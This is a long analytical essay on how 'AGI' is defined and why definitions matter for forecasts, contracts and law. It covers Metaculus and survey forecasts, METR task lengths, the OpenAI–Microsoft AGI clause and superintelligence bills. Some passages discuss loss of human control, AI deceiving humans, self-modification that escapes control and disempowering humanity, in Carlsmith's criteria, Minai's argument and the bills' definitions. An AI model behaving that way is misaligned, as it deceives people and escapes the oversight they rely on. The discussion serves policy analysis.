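Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argues that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models come close to this. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

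Appealing to all computable problems doesn't help either side much. Hassabis's condition is too easy to meet, because a home computer from the 1980s could also run any learning program, given enough time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues set a condition that nothing could meet, since any finite system covers only a tiny part of an infinite space, and "general" doesn't ordinarily mean covering everything.

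Hassabis makes a better argument when he points out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone for aircraft design specifically. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that engineers reuse abilities that evolved for other purposes, but being able to reuse abilities so widely is much of what "general" usually means. Carlsen's losses to computers are evidence about his skill at chess, but little evidence about the range of things he could learn.

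Range also depends on what counts as the agent. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that people using computers or working in organisations come closer to general intelligence than individuals on their own, though institutions also have blind spots.

The premise about energy assumes that tasks have to be learned separately. Suppose each of ten jobs takes 10 weeks to learn, but 8 of those weeks go on reading and arithmetic, which every job needs. Learning the jobs separately would take 100 weeks, but someone who learned reading and arithmetic only once could learn all ten in 8 + 10 × 2 = 28 weeks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning tasks together can help when they share structure, but warn that unrelated tasks can interfere with one another. They cite AlphaFold as evidence that a specialist does best, and doubt that one AI could match specialists at both predicting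 protein structures and folding laundry unless it had specialised parts. But a system with specialised parts could still be general as a whole.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a goal. An SAI system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks that humans can't do. This is broader than most definitions of AGI. The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule it out, because it covers only human tasks and useful ones, but the same defence works for definitions of AGI that are limited to human tasks. They leave "useful" undefined and consider its definition largely separate from their argument, but that definition determines which tasks outside the human range count, much as Goertzel's priors do.

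They measure SAI by how fast a system learns new skills. An examiner would still need a sample of tasks, so the problem of choosing a list remains. Speed alone also favours a system that already has most of the skill built in, which is why Chollet's formula accounts for prior knowledge. LeCun seems to want a similar correction. He has since suggested that real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

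### A contested word and the people who profit from it

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* predicts that more evidence of what AI can do will not by itself end the dispute over "AGI", because people may agree about the facts and still dispute the word. The paper draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's account of "essentially contested concepts", terms from politics, art and morality that competent speakers dispute without end because the words praise as well as describe. "Intelligence" is also a compliment, has many components, and remains open to revision as new cases appear. Its rival users know that others dispute it.

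One of Gallie's conditions is that the rivals recognise a shared example, and the paper leaves open whether AGI meets it. Even the obvious candidate, human beings, is disputed, because Goldfeder and colleagues deny that people are general. Much of the disagreement may also come from using one term for different things. If everyone used separate words for a system that does office work and one that also makes coffee, a good part of the argument would end, and the rest would be about which system deserved the more impressive name.

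Communities can settle such questions by convention. In 2006, astronomers voted to adopt a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, although they agreed about its size and orbit. Some people still object, but textbook writers have a rule to follow. A vote on AGI would be harder to accept because so much money and prestige depend on the result.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, focus on those interests. They argue that definitions of AGI mainly suit a fringe ideology or the people trying to build it, and that the term has no precise meaning. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". The promise of AGI nevertheless helps attract investment and public money, and justify limits on regulation. It can also make present problems seem less urgent. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said people need not worry about AI's climate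 emissions because AGI will solve climate change.

This is a good reason to distrust announcements like Jensen Huang's, which came without a definition, but a weaker reason to drop the term. A definition can serve its author's interests and still be clear and useful, and people can check that without knowing the author's motives. Some definitions also don't favour the sellers. ARC Prize's is strict enough that the foundation declined to call Astra AGI, and Marcus, a critic of the industry, helped write the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests a more useful response, which is to publish alongside each definition who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies and checks the results, and who may revise it.

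In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI is a bad goal for the field even when no one has a commercial motive for promoting it. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. A shared word hides disagreement, and vague claims are hard to refute by experiment. Definitions that look purely technical conceal judgements about what is valuable; their examples include Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Money and luck can decide which goals researchers adopt. Developers put off deciding what a tool is for because it is supposed to do everything, and people outside a few rich companies have little say.

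They are most convincing on vagueness. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system does, the variety of data it accepts, and whether its test material was new to it. Two researchers could therefore both report "better generality" after measuring different things. But they find the same faults in the rest of machine learning and do not compare it with AGI projects, so their claim that AGI makes those faults worse rests mostly on examples.

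Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out that better definitions would avoid the traps. But they argue that the field needs many specific goals, and that the terms "intelligence" and "generality" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is more attractive than AGI, but people disagree at least as much about what benefits human beings, so it could create the same illusion of consensus.

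Even if Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that AGI should not be pursued, it does not follow that nothing could be AGI. Similarly, "gold" names an element even though chemists were right to give up trying to make it from lead.

### Intelligence without fixed goals

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that the usual definitions leave out the most general part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition, for example, starts with a finished agent, a separate environment and a clear goal, and setting a goal already defines a problem. Weinbaum and Veitas think general intelligence starts earlier, when a system forms or finds the problems it will go on to solve.

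They also argue that scoring an agent on a "universal goal" that combined all goals would not remove this limitation, because any action that served some goals would harm others. This resembles the no-free-lunch theorems. If every goal has an exact opposite with the same weight, an action that scores 0.9 on one scores 0.1 on the other, so every action averages 0.5. Goertzel's measure avoids this by weighting goals unequally, but someone then has to choose the weights, and Weinbaum and Veitas would count that choice as part of what needs explaining.

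Weinbaum and Veitas propose to treat intelligence as a process by which agents, boundaries and goals take shape, which they call "open-ended intelligence". For example, babies learn to talk although nothing they say at first is clear, and two strangers may begin to interact without knowing each other's goals and form new ones as they go. A score on a fixed list of tasks would miss this process.

However, processes that create their own goals are hard to compare. If one child takes up chess and another takes up gardening, both have formed goals, but saying which did so more intelligently requires an outside standard. Weinbaum and Veitas accept that their concept can never be made fully clear, and offer it as a complement to the ordinary one. An examiner could still test for this kind of intelligence by giving a system a month and a vague brief, then asking experts whether the problems it chose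 were worth solving. The score would depend on the experts' values, but nobody would have to set the goals beforehand.

### Reasons to keep the term

In a 2014 survey of the field, Goertzel defended the term with what he called the core AGI hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, creating and studying systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is different in kind from creating and studying much narrower ones. If this is true, "AGI" marks a real division in engineering, even if nobody can draw the exact boundary.

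The history of AI gives the hypothesis mixed support. Decades of better chess programs did not produce one that could also write letters, whereas training on a very wide range of text produced models that could do many things. But Goldblum and colleagues describe how one type of network, the transformer, has replaced specialised methods for images, speech and language. Engineers can use much the same design for a narrow system or a broad one, so the difference may lie mainly in the data and the amount of training. Generality would then be a matter of degree, and the hypothesis would be wrong about a difference in kind, though the term would still be useful.

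Goertzel also concluded that testing for human-level AGI might be relatively easy, for example with the Turing test or a robot that graduates from school, but that partial progress was harder to measure. So far the reverse is closer to the truth. Researchers have many usable, though disputed, measures of progress. Language models have passed some versions of the Turing test, but this hasn't persuaded people that AGI has arrived.

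This may be because, as the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving pointed out in June 2026, a vague destination is clear from far away but becomes unclear as one approaches. For a driver leaving Edinburgh, "London" is a good enough destination, because every part of London lies in roughly the same direction. At the edge of the city the driver needs a street name, and passengers who had agreed on the route until then may want different turnings. Similarly, "AGI" could guide researchers in 2007, when nearly every definition pointed away from chess programs, and still be too vague to settle whether a particular model qualifies.

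Disagreement over what counts as AGI does little to show that AGI is near. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* makes that inference in its title, but one reader rightly objected that people also disagree about what the second coming will look like, which hardly shows that it is imminent. If people would disagree with a probability of 90% when AGI is near and 80% when it is far away, seeing them disagree would raise a 50% probability that it is near to only about 53%. Researchers were already disagreeing about definitions in 2007, when no machine came close to meeting most of them.

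Disagreement about whether a particular system qualifies as AGI is better evidence of progress towards it. Hardly anyone argued that Deep Blue was AGI, whereas informed people now argue about whether Astra is, because Astra meets some serious definitions and fails others. This evidence can still mislead if the definitions have become easier to meet. Scientific American reported that common definitions have dropped physical tasks, so some of the apparent progress comes from the change in definitions.

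## What the choice of definition changes in forecasts

A definition of AGI that leaves out physical tasks is easier to meet, so the expected date should be earlier. Two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, show roughly how much earlier.

### Two questions on one website

Metaculus opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. Barnett wrote a stricter version, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, in August 2020. Each question requires a single system to meet all four of its criteria.

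| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it |
| Scores 90% on a test of common sense in reading | Averages 90% on a large multiple-choice exam, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Beats three quarters of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
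| Explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model car from written instructions, given a suitable robot body |

The system must also be unified, which rules out four separate programs packaged together. For example, it should be able to explain how it solved an exam problem.

Metaculus publishes the date by which its forecasters, taken together, see a 50% chance of success:

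| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | – |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | 6 years 2 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 | – |

So the stricter definition has added between three and six years. Much of that probably comes from the model car. In October 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, more than four years before the median for general AI. Leading models were already doing well on exams and programming problems, which leaves the robot as the main obstacle. However, only 175 people had answered the Turing test question, compared with about 1,800 for general AI.

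Metaculus' median date for general AI has moved by about as much as the gap between the forecasts for the two definitions, even while the definition stayed the same. The median was April 2030 in February 2025, slipped by three and a half years, and has since returned to April 2030. The forecasters' range of uncertainty is also much wider than that gap. In October 2026, they gave a 50% chance that general AI would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036.

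In October, forecasters on the same site expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from the September 2027 forecast for weakly general AI, that would be January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians from different groups of people can't be added exactly, but some forecasters may well expect superintelligence before general AI, which by the site's definition requires a robot that can build a model car.

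### Why the weaker question is still open

Neither question had resolved by October 2026, and Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open in early December. The biggest obstacle for weakly general AI is the Turing test, which *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail.

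The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so nobody can win its silver medal. Somebody would have to run an equivalent test instead, and Metaculus would have to accept it as equivalent. The organisers last held the contest in 2019, in a very different format. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025.

Passing a short Turing test does not settle a forecast that requires a longer one. Alan Turing wrote of "five minutes of questioning", and a commenter on *Large language models pass the Turing test* pointed out that machines have now met that standard, about 25 years later than he predicted. In one trial, participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A bettor on the prediction market *AGI When?* thought this was strong evidence that AI would soon pass the full test, but noted that the chats lasted five minutes, while the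 market required two hours.

One bettor in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is also hard to meet, since a model trained on much of the web has very probably seen more.

These problems may explain why the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved ten months later between October 2025 and June 2026, to June 2028, even though AI improved a great deal in that time. Forecasters may have thought a machine could pass the tests but doubted that anyone would organise them.

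### Every task or every occupation

Changing the wording of a definition can move a forecast date much further than adding a robotics requirement. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2023 and published the results in 2024. According to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all *tasks* by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would do so at all *occupations* by 2116.

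The forecast date for machines doing every occupation better than people should not be later than the date for machines doing every task better. Occupations consist of tasks. A dentist's tasks, for example, include drilling teeth, reading X-rays and calming nervous patients. A machine that does every task better than people can therefore do every occupation better. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because some tasks are not part of anybody's job.

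Both questions were about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. But AI Impacts put the two questions to different researchers, chosen at random, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. The group asked about occupations also began with particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last automated. This probably made them think of the jobs hardest to automate. The group asked about "all tasks" could more easily take the phrase to mean nearly all tasks.

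Treating the two questions as versions of one and combining the answers gives a median of 2073. Because the two sets of answers are incompatible, it is hard to say what that date is a forecast of. The date for tasks was also unstable, since the 2022 survey had put it twelve years later, at 2059. These surveys now mainly record what researchers thought before models that reason at length appeared.

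A newer survey covers a different group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* roughly describes its participants as "junior AI professionals" who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2040. They do not represent the whole field, so the difference between 2040 and 2047 does not show that researchers in general changed their minds.

### Measuring generality in hours

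Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed replacing the single threshold with a scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI has to recognise objects in pictures and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-hour AGI has to do most tasks that take a professional an hour, such as writing a short article or diagnosing a patient.

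Ngo extends this to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats n experts working together for time t, and Ngo thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Ngo bases the scale on the idea that staying coherent over a long task is very difficult, even for people. In 2023, *Clarifying and predicting AGI* rated existing systems as 1-second AGIs that were close to the 1-minute level and a couple of years from the 1-hour level.

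METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a related measure. It estimates how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra were about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that these lengths were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) admits that a forecast of growth for the whole year, made in mid-January, already looked too low by early March.

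This result does not make Astra a 12-hour AGI by Ngo's definition. METR's tasks all involve software, whereas Ngo's definition covers most cognitive work, so a model could write a day's worth of code and still be very bad at a day of negotiation. METR also measures how often a model succeeds, while Ngo compares the model with experts, who also fail at some tasks. A model that succeeds at a 12-hour task half the time would beat most experts if they succeed only 40% of the time, but would fall far short of them if they nearly always succeed.

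The forecast date depends heavily on the required success rate. The 12-hour task length at 50% success is about ten times the 70-minute length at 80% success, a gap of 3.4 doublings. At the estimated pace, models can complete tasks of a given length half the time 13 to 15 months before they can complete them 80% of the time.

### Milestones and effects

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts particular abilities instead of AGI. *AI 2027* used a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming that an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The group has since switched to an "Automated Coder", which a company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

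The definition of an Automated Coder is easier to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose a company's engineers can produce 100 units of work without AI, the AI can produce 120 without them, and together they produce 300. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an Automated Coder. But laying off the engineers would still be foolish, because output would fall from 300 units to 120.

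In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he lowered his estimate of the task length it would require, at 80% success, from three years to one. If the task length AI can handle doubles steadily every four months, that cut saves 1.6 doublings, which accounts for only about six months of the change. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers.

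The group also has two harder milestones. A company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than the top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, usually as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Ben Mann's version is closer to a test of ability, because AI meets it once it could get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. A definition based on effects avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but when AI meets it depends on much besides the technology. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast by a group of experienced forecasters, notes that an AI could pass a demanding Turing test and have little economic effect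 because of regulation or high costs. An AI could also transform the economy while still failing the test because judges can tell it from a person.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will arrive less than four years after AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs. It predicts that the earlier AI will take longer than that to spread through the economy. On that view, superhuman AI would probably arrive before the full economic effects of human-level AI.

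### How much of the disagreement is about words

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several things that people may mean by "AI timelines", from the time until a system has some ability to the time until everyone is dead. Forecasters may therefore disagree mostly about definitions. If so, their dates should converge once they all use the same one.

In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063. Since all three used the same definition, it explains none of the 36-year spread. The spread among forecasters generally is probably smaller, because these three were known for disagreeing.

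Wording matters much more in other comparisons. Kokotajlo's 2027 is 89 years earlier than the 2116 that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave for all occupations. Their date for all tasks, 2047, is only 20 years after Kokotajlo's, so the choice of question accounts for 69 of the 89 years.

Applying a common definition can even reverse the order of forecasts. Erdil's date for remote jobs, 2063, is 53 years earlier than the researchers' 2116. But the researchers also expect machines to do all tasks by 2047, and "all tasks" includes everything that remote workers do. Their answer about tasks therefore implies that machines will do remote jobs by 2047, at least 16 years before Erdil's date.

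The latest forecasts are closer together. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz gives the same milestone a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. These two forecasts seem to differ by about a year at most. Metaculus' date for general AI is later, April 2030, but its robot requirement could explain much of that difference.

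Lifland's forecasts have shifted by several years even for a fixed definition. In April 2025, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, so the harder definition added a year. By January 2026, the median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI had moved to 2035. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave that milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

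The November change was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated from such evidence to a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The choice of method changed the date by more than the gap between a superhuman coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in Lifland's 2025 forecast.

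Forecasters who expect AGI at different times may also disagree about things unrelated to its definition, such as how much AI will improve in the next year. Events can settle that kind of disagreement. A later review published with *AI Timelines*, a dialogue between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, found that Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 were somewhat too aggressive, but that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario.

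## What the choice of definition changes in safety work, contracts and law

Forecasters who define AGI differently predict different dates for its arrival. When a law or contract uses the term, the definition can also determine whether someone goes to prison or loses billions of dollars. One argument for leaving the term out of such documents is that people could claim or deny that a system is AGI whenever it suited them, and so dispute whether a safety rule applies. Rules should instead name the property that makes a system dangerous, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon.

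The first premise is only partly true. A duty to report serious accidents could apply to every AI company, whatever its systems can do. Safety research needs no cut-off either, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts that research on how systems behave can proceed without the label "AGI". But expensive duties do need one. No government would test every spreadsheet program before its release, so a law that requires testing has to specify which programs it covers.

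The second premise is too strong. Courts routinely apply vague terms such as "reasonable care", and drivers don't decide whether their own driving was careful. People can apply a disputed word however they like mainly when the document leaves it undefined and an interested party decides whether it applies. *Definitional alignment* compares this to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which is suspect even if its technical content is good.

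Naming the dangerous property lets people use evidence in the dispute. Suppose examiners ask 100 novices to plan the production of a known toxin and let half of them use a new model. If 4 of the 50 without the model succeed and 10 of the 50 with it do, the model seems to have raised the success rate from 8% to 20%. People can still argue about the sample size and how much help is too much, but they don't have to decide whether the model is intelligent. However, a list of properties can omit a danger that nobody foresaw.

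### Five properties behind one word

Most definitions of AGI combine several of the following properties, which matter for different risks.

| Property | Risk it matters most for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Job losses across the economy | Displaced workers have fewer other occupations to move into |
| Level of skill | Misuse, such as weapons or hacking | A single expert skill can be enough |
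| Autonomy | Accidents that spread | Nobody checks each step |
| Ability to learn | Safety tests that go out of date | The system can change after the examiners have finished |
| Ability to plan | Loss of human control | Steps that look harmless can lead to a harmful result |

A narrow system can be dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described altering a program for designing medicines so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them, and making them would have taken further skill, but the program needed no breadth to propose them. The computer worm that Robert Morris released in 1988 had even less ability, yet it copied itself from machine to machine without supervision and disrupted thousands of them.

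The first public version of ChatGPT, by contrast, would attempt almost any written task. But it did nothing until a user typed something, kept no memories between conversations and was not an expert in anything very dangerous. It could mislead people or write spam, but it could hardly cause a catastrophe. A safety rule triggered by breadth would have covered ChatGPT but not the toxin program.

In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith proposed an alternative to AGI that covers systems with three properties. They are advanced, meaning that they outperform the best people at some skill that brings real power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They plan, meaning that they pursue objectives by using a model of the world to choose their actions. They are also strategically aware, meaning that this model is good enough to represent what they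 could gain from having power over people.

Carlsmith's definition requires less breadth than most definitions of AGI, but more of the abilities that would make a system hard to stop. An AI that was brilliant at business and understood law and politics could meet all his conditions, even if it could not make coffee or follow a film. A chess program would not meet them, though it plans and plays better than any person, because its model of the world contains only a chessboard. Nor would the toxin program, which doesn't plan.

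That makes it useful for thinking about loss of control but a poor trigger for rules about misuse, because a person can supply the planning that the toxin program lacks. Regulators would also have to decide which skills bring "real power" and how to test for strategic awareness.

### Skill in the service of any goal

Neither Carlsmith's conditions nor the formal measures of intelligence depend on whether a system's goals are good or bad. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent scores well by collecting rewards, whatever it has to do to get them. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 if an ambulance reaches the hospital, and another, equally simple, gives a reward of 1 if it doesn't. An agent that learns to succeed in both environments scores higher than one that succeeds only in the first. Legg and Veness's test has the same symmetry because it reverses rewards at random.

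An examiner can use Goertzel's prior over goals or Chollet's values for tasks to give good goals more weight. Those weights reflect what the examiner considers important and don't show what a system will pursue once nobody is setting its tasks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. In the formal measures, the goal is supplied from outside and is separate from skill by definition, so they do not prove the thesis about real systems. AIXI illustrates it in principle, since the same design would pursue whatever earned it rewards, but this does not show which combinations of skill and goals training is likely to produce.

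Minai objects that skill and safety are hard to separate in a real agent. He lists thirteen "performance attributes" that an agent needs to cope with the world, including autonomy, self-motivation, creativity and lifelong learning, and contrasts them with "safety attributes" such as obedience and honesty. An agent creative enough to find its own way to a goal can also deceive people, and one that keeps learning may lose the good behaviour its makers gave it. Minai concludes that perfect alignment is impossible and that developers should aim for "bounded alignment", in which almost everyone affected finds the agent's behaviour acceptable almost all the time. People expect no more than this from one another or from trained animals.

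Minai's argument supports the claim that capable agents can do harm better than the claim that they will want to. Surgeons, for example, know many ways to kill a patient, but very few use them. Minai also overstates what usefulness requires. He claims that even a robot waiter would need all thirteen performance attributes, but one of them is the ability to do things people can't, and human waiters do the job without it.

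His point about learning is harder to answer. If experience can change an agent's goals, a test of those goals before release is reliable only for a while, and examiners would have to repeat it.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement gave "AGI" more legal force than any enacted American statute has. Under one clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

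The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter was too loose to determine when AGI had been achieved. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement contained a more precise definition. Under that definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

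A profit threshold is a poor definition of intelligence. A narrow program that designed one extremely profitable drug might meet it, while a highly capable general system with equally capable competitors might never earn so much. The threshold makes more sense as a contract term, because investors wanted their money before Microsoft's rights lapsed, and it was defined by that condition. In that respect, the companies followed the advice to name the property that matters, although they still called it AGI.

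Someone still had to judge whether a system was capable of earning $100 billion. Until October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might declare AGI prematurely. OpenAI (2025) then announced terms that required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that did not mention AGI.

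| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

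The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder also reported this. Two months earlier, the companies had said that the contractual definition remained the same.

When Greg Brockman made his personal claim about AGI in September 2026, the announced terms no longer depended on whether he was right. Under the earlier terms, a personal remark would probably not have counted as a declaration. But if OpenAI had officially declared AGI, the panel would have had to examine the claim, and the revenue share would have ended if the panel agreed. The contract had been one of the few arrangements that required someone other than the seller to check a claim of AGI.

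### How companies plan for AGI and decide on releases

Google DeepMind has used the term AGI to plan research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues prepare for systems at level 4 of the company's grid, defined as performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. People often could not check such a system's work unaided, so the plan includes using AI to help them supervise it. Systems far beyond human ability might need other methods.

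Choosing a level helps researchers decide which problems to work on. Much of their research should still apply if the first dangerous system turns out to be slightly above or below that level. The paper's plan also addresses misuse before systems reach that level, partly by testing models for particular dangerous capabilities.

Laboratories' rules for releasing models also rely on such capabilities. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold for weapons if, for example, it gives meaningful help to novices trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then add safeguards before releasing it. A model that has no lasting memory and can't see or hear could reach this threshold while falling far short of AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues'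 list. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also used capability thresholds.

These thresholds are clearer than "AGI", but a company that sets its own threshold and judges its own model still has a stake in the result. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends that governments require official tests of the most advanced models before release and consider prohibiting the most dangerous capabilities. A rule for the "most advanced" models never becomes obsolete, because the standard rises as the technology improves, but a model can fall below that standard without becoming any safer.

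### Bills that define AGI and superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. People who break the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

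Superintelligence usually means AI that is well beyond human ability. The first part of this definition also covers a system that only *matches* people across a broad range of tasks, which many others call AGI, so it would ban AGI as well. "Broad range" also requires less than "most" or "all". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement. The ban might have covered Astra, depending on how a court read "broad range".

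When Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both reported that it covered systems that *exceed* human ability. A machine exactly as capable as an ordinary adult would be illegal under the summary's wording, but not under the reported wording unless it also met the other part of the definition.

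The part about disempowering humanity comes closer to describing the danger, and resembles Carlsmith's definition. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so regulators would have to rely on signs of lesser abilities. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Naming properties makes a rule clearer only if the properties are well defined, and "deceive humans", read literally, covers a poker program that bluffs.

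Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had used some of the same wording a year earlier in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, with a very different result. Their bill defines superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds people across most domains or tasks, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. A system must have all three characteristics, so one with human-level skill that could not modify itself in this way would not qualify.

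Hawley and Blumenthal also use computing power, rather than this definition, to decide which developers their rules would cover. Developers who trained a system with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part in a government testing programme, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. Officials running the programme would study, among other things, whether the systems might become superintelligent.

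Anyone with the training records can check the number of operations, but it is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations would take only 0.5 × 10^26 two years later, and the new model's developer would be exempt. The bill partly addresses this by letting the energy secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it. A narrow system such as the toxin program would also stay far below the limit.

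The same bill defines "loss of control" less carefully, including any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that writes 300 words when its developer told it to write 200 would qualify. The developer would not be fined for that, but officials who had to collect data on such incidents could find millions of trivial ones.

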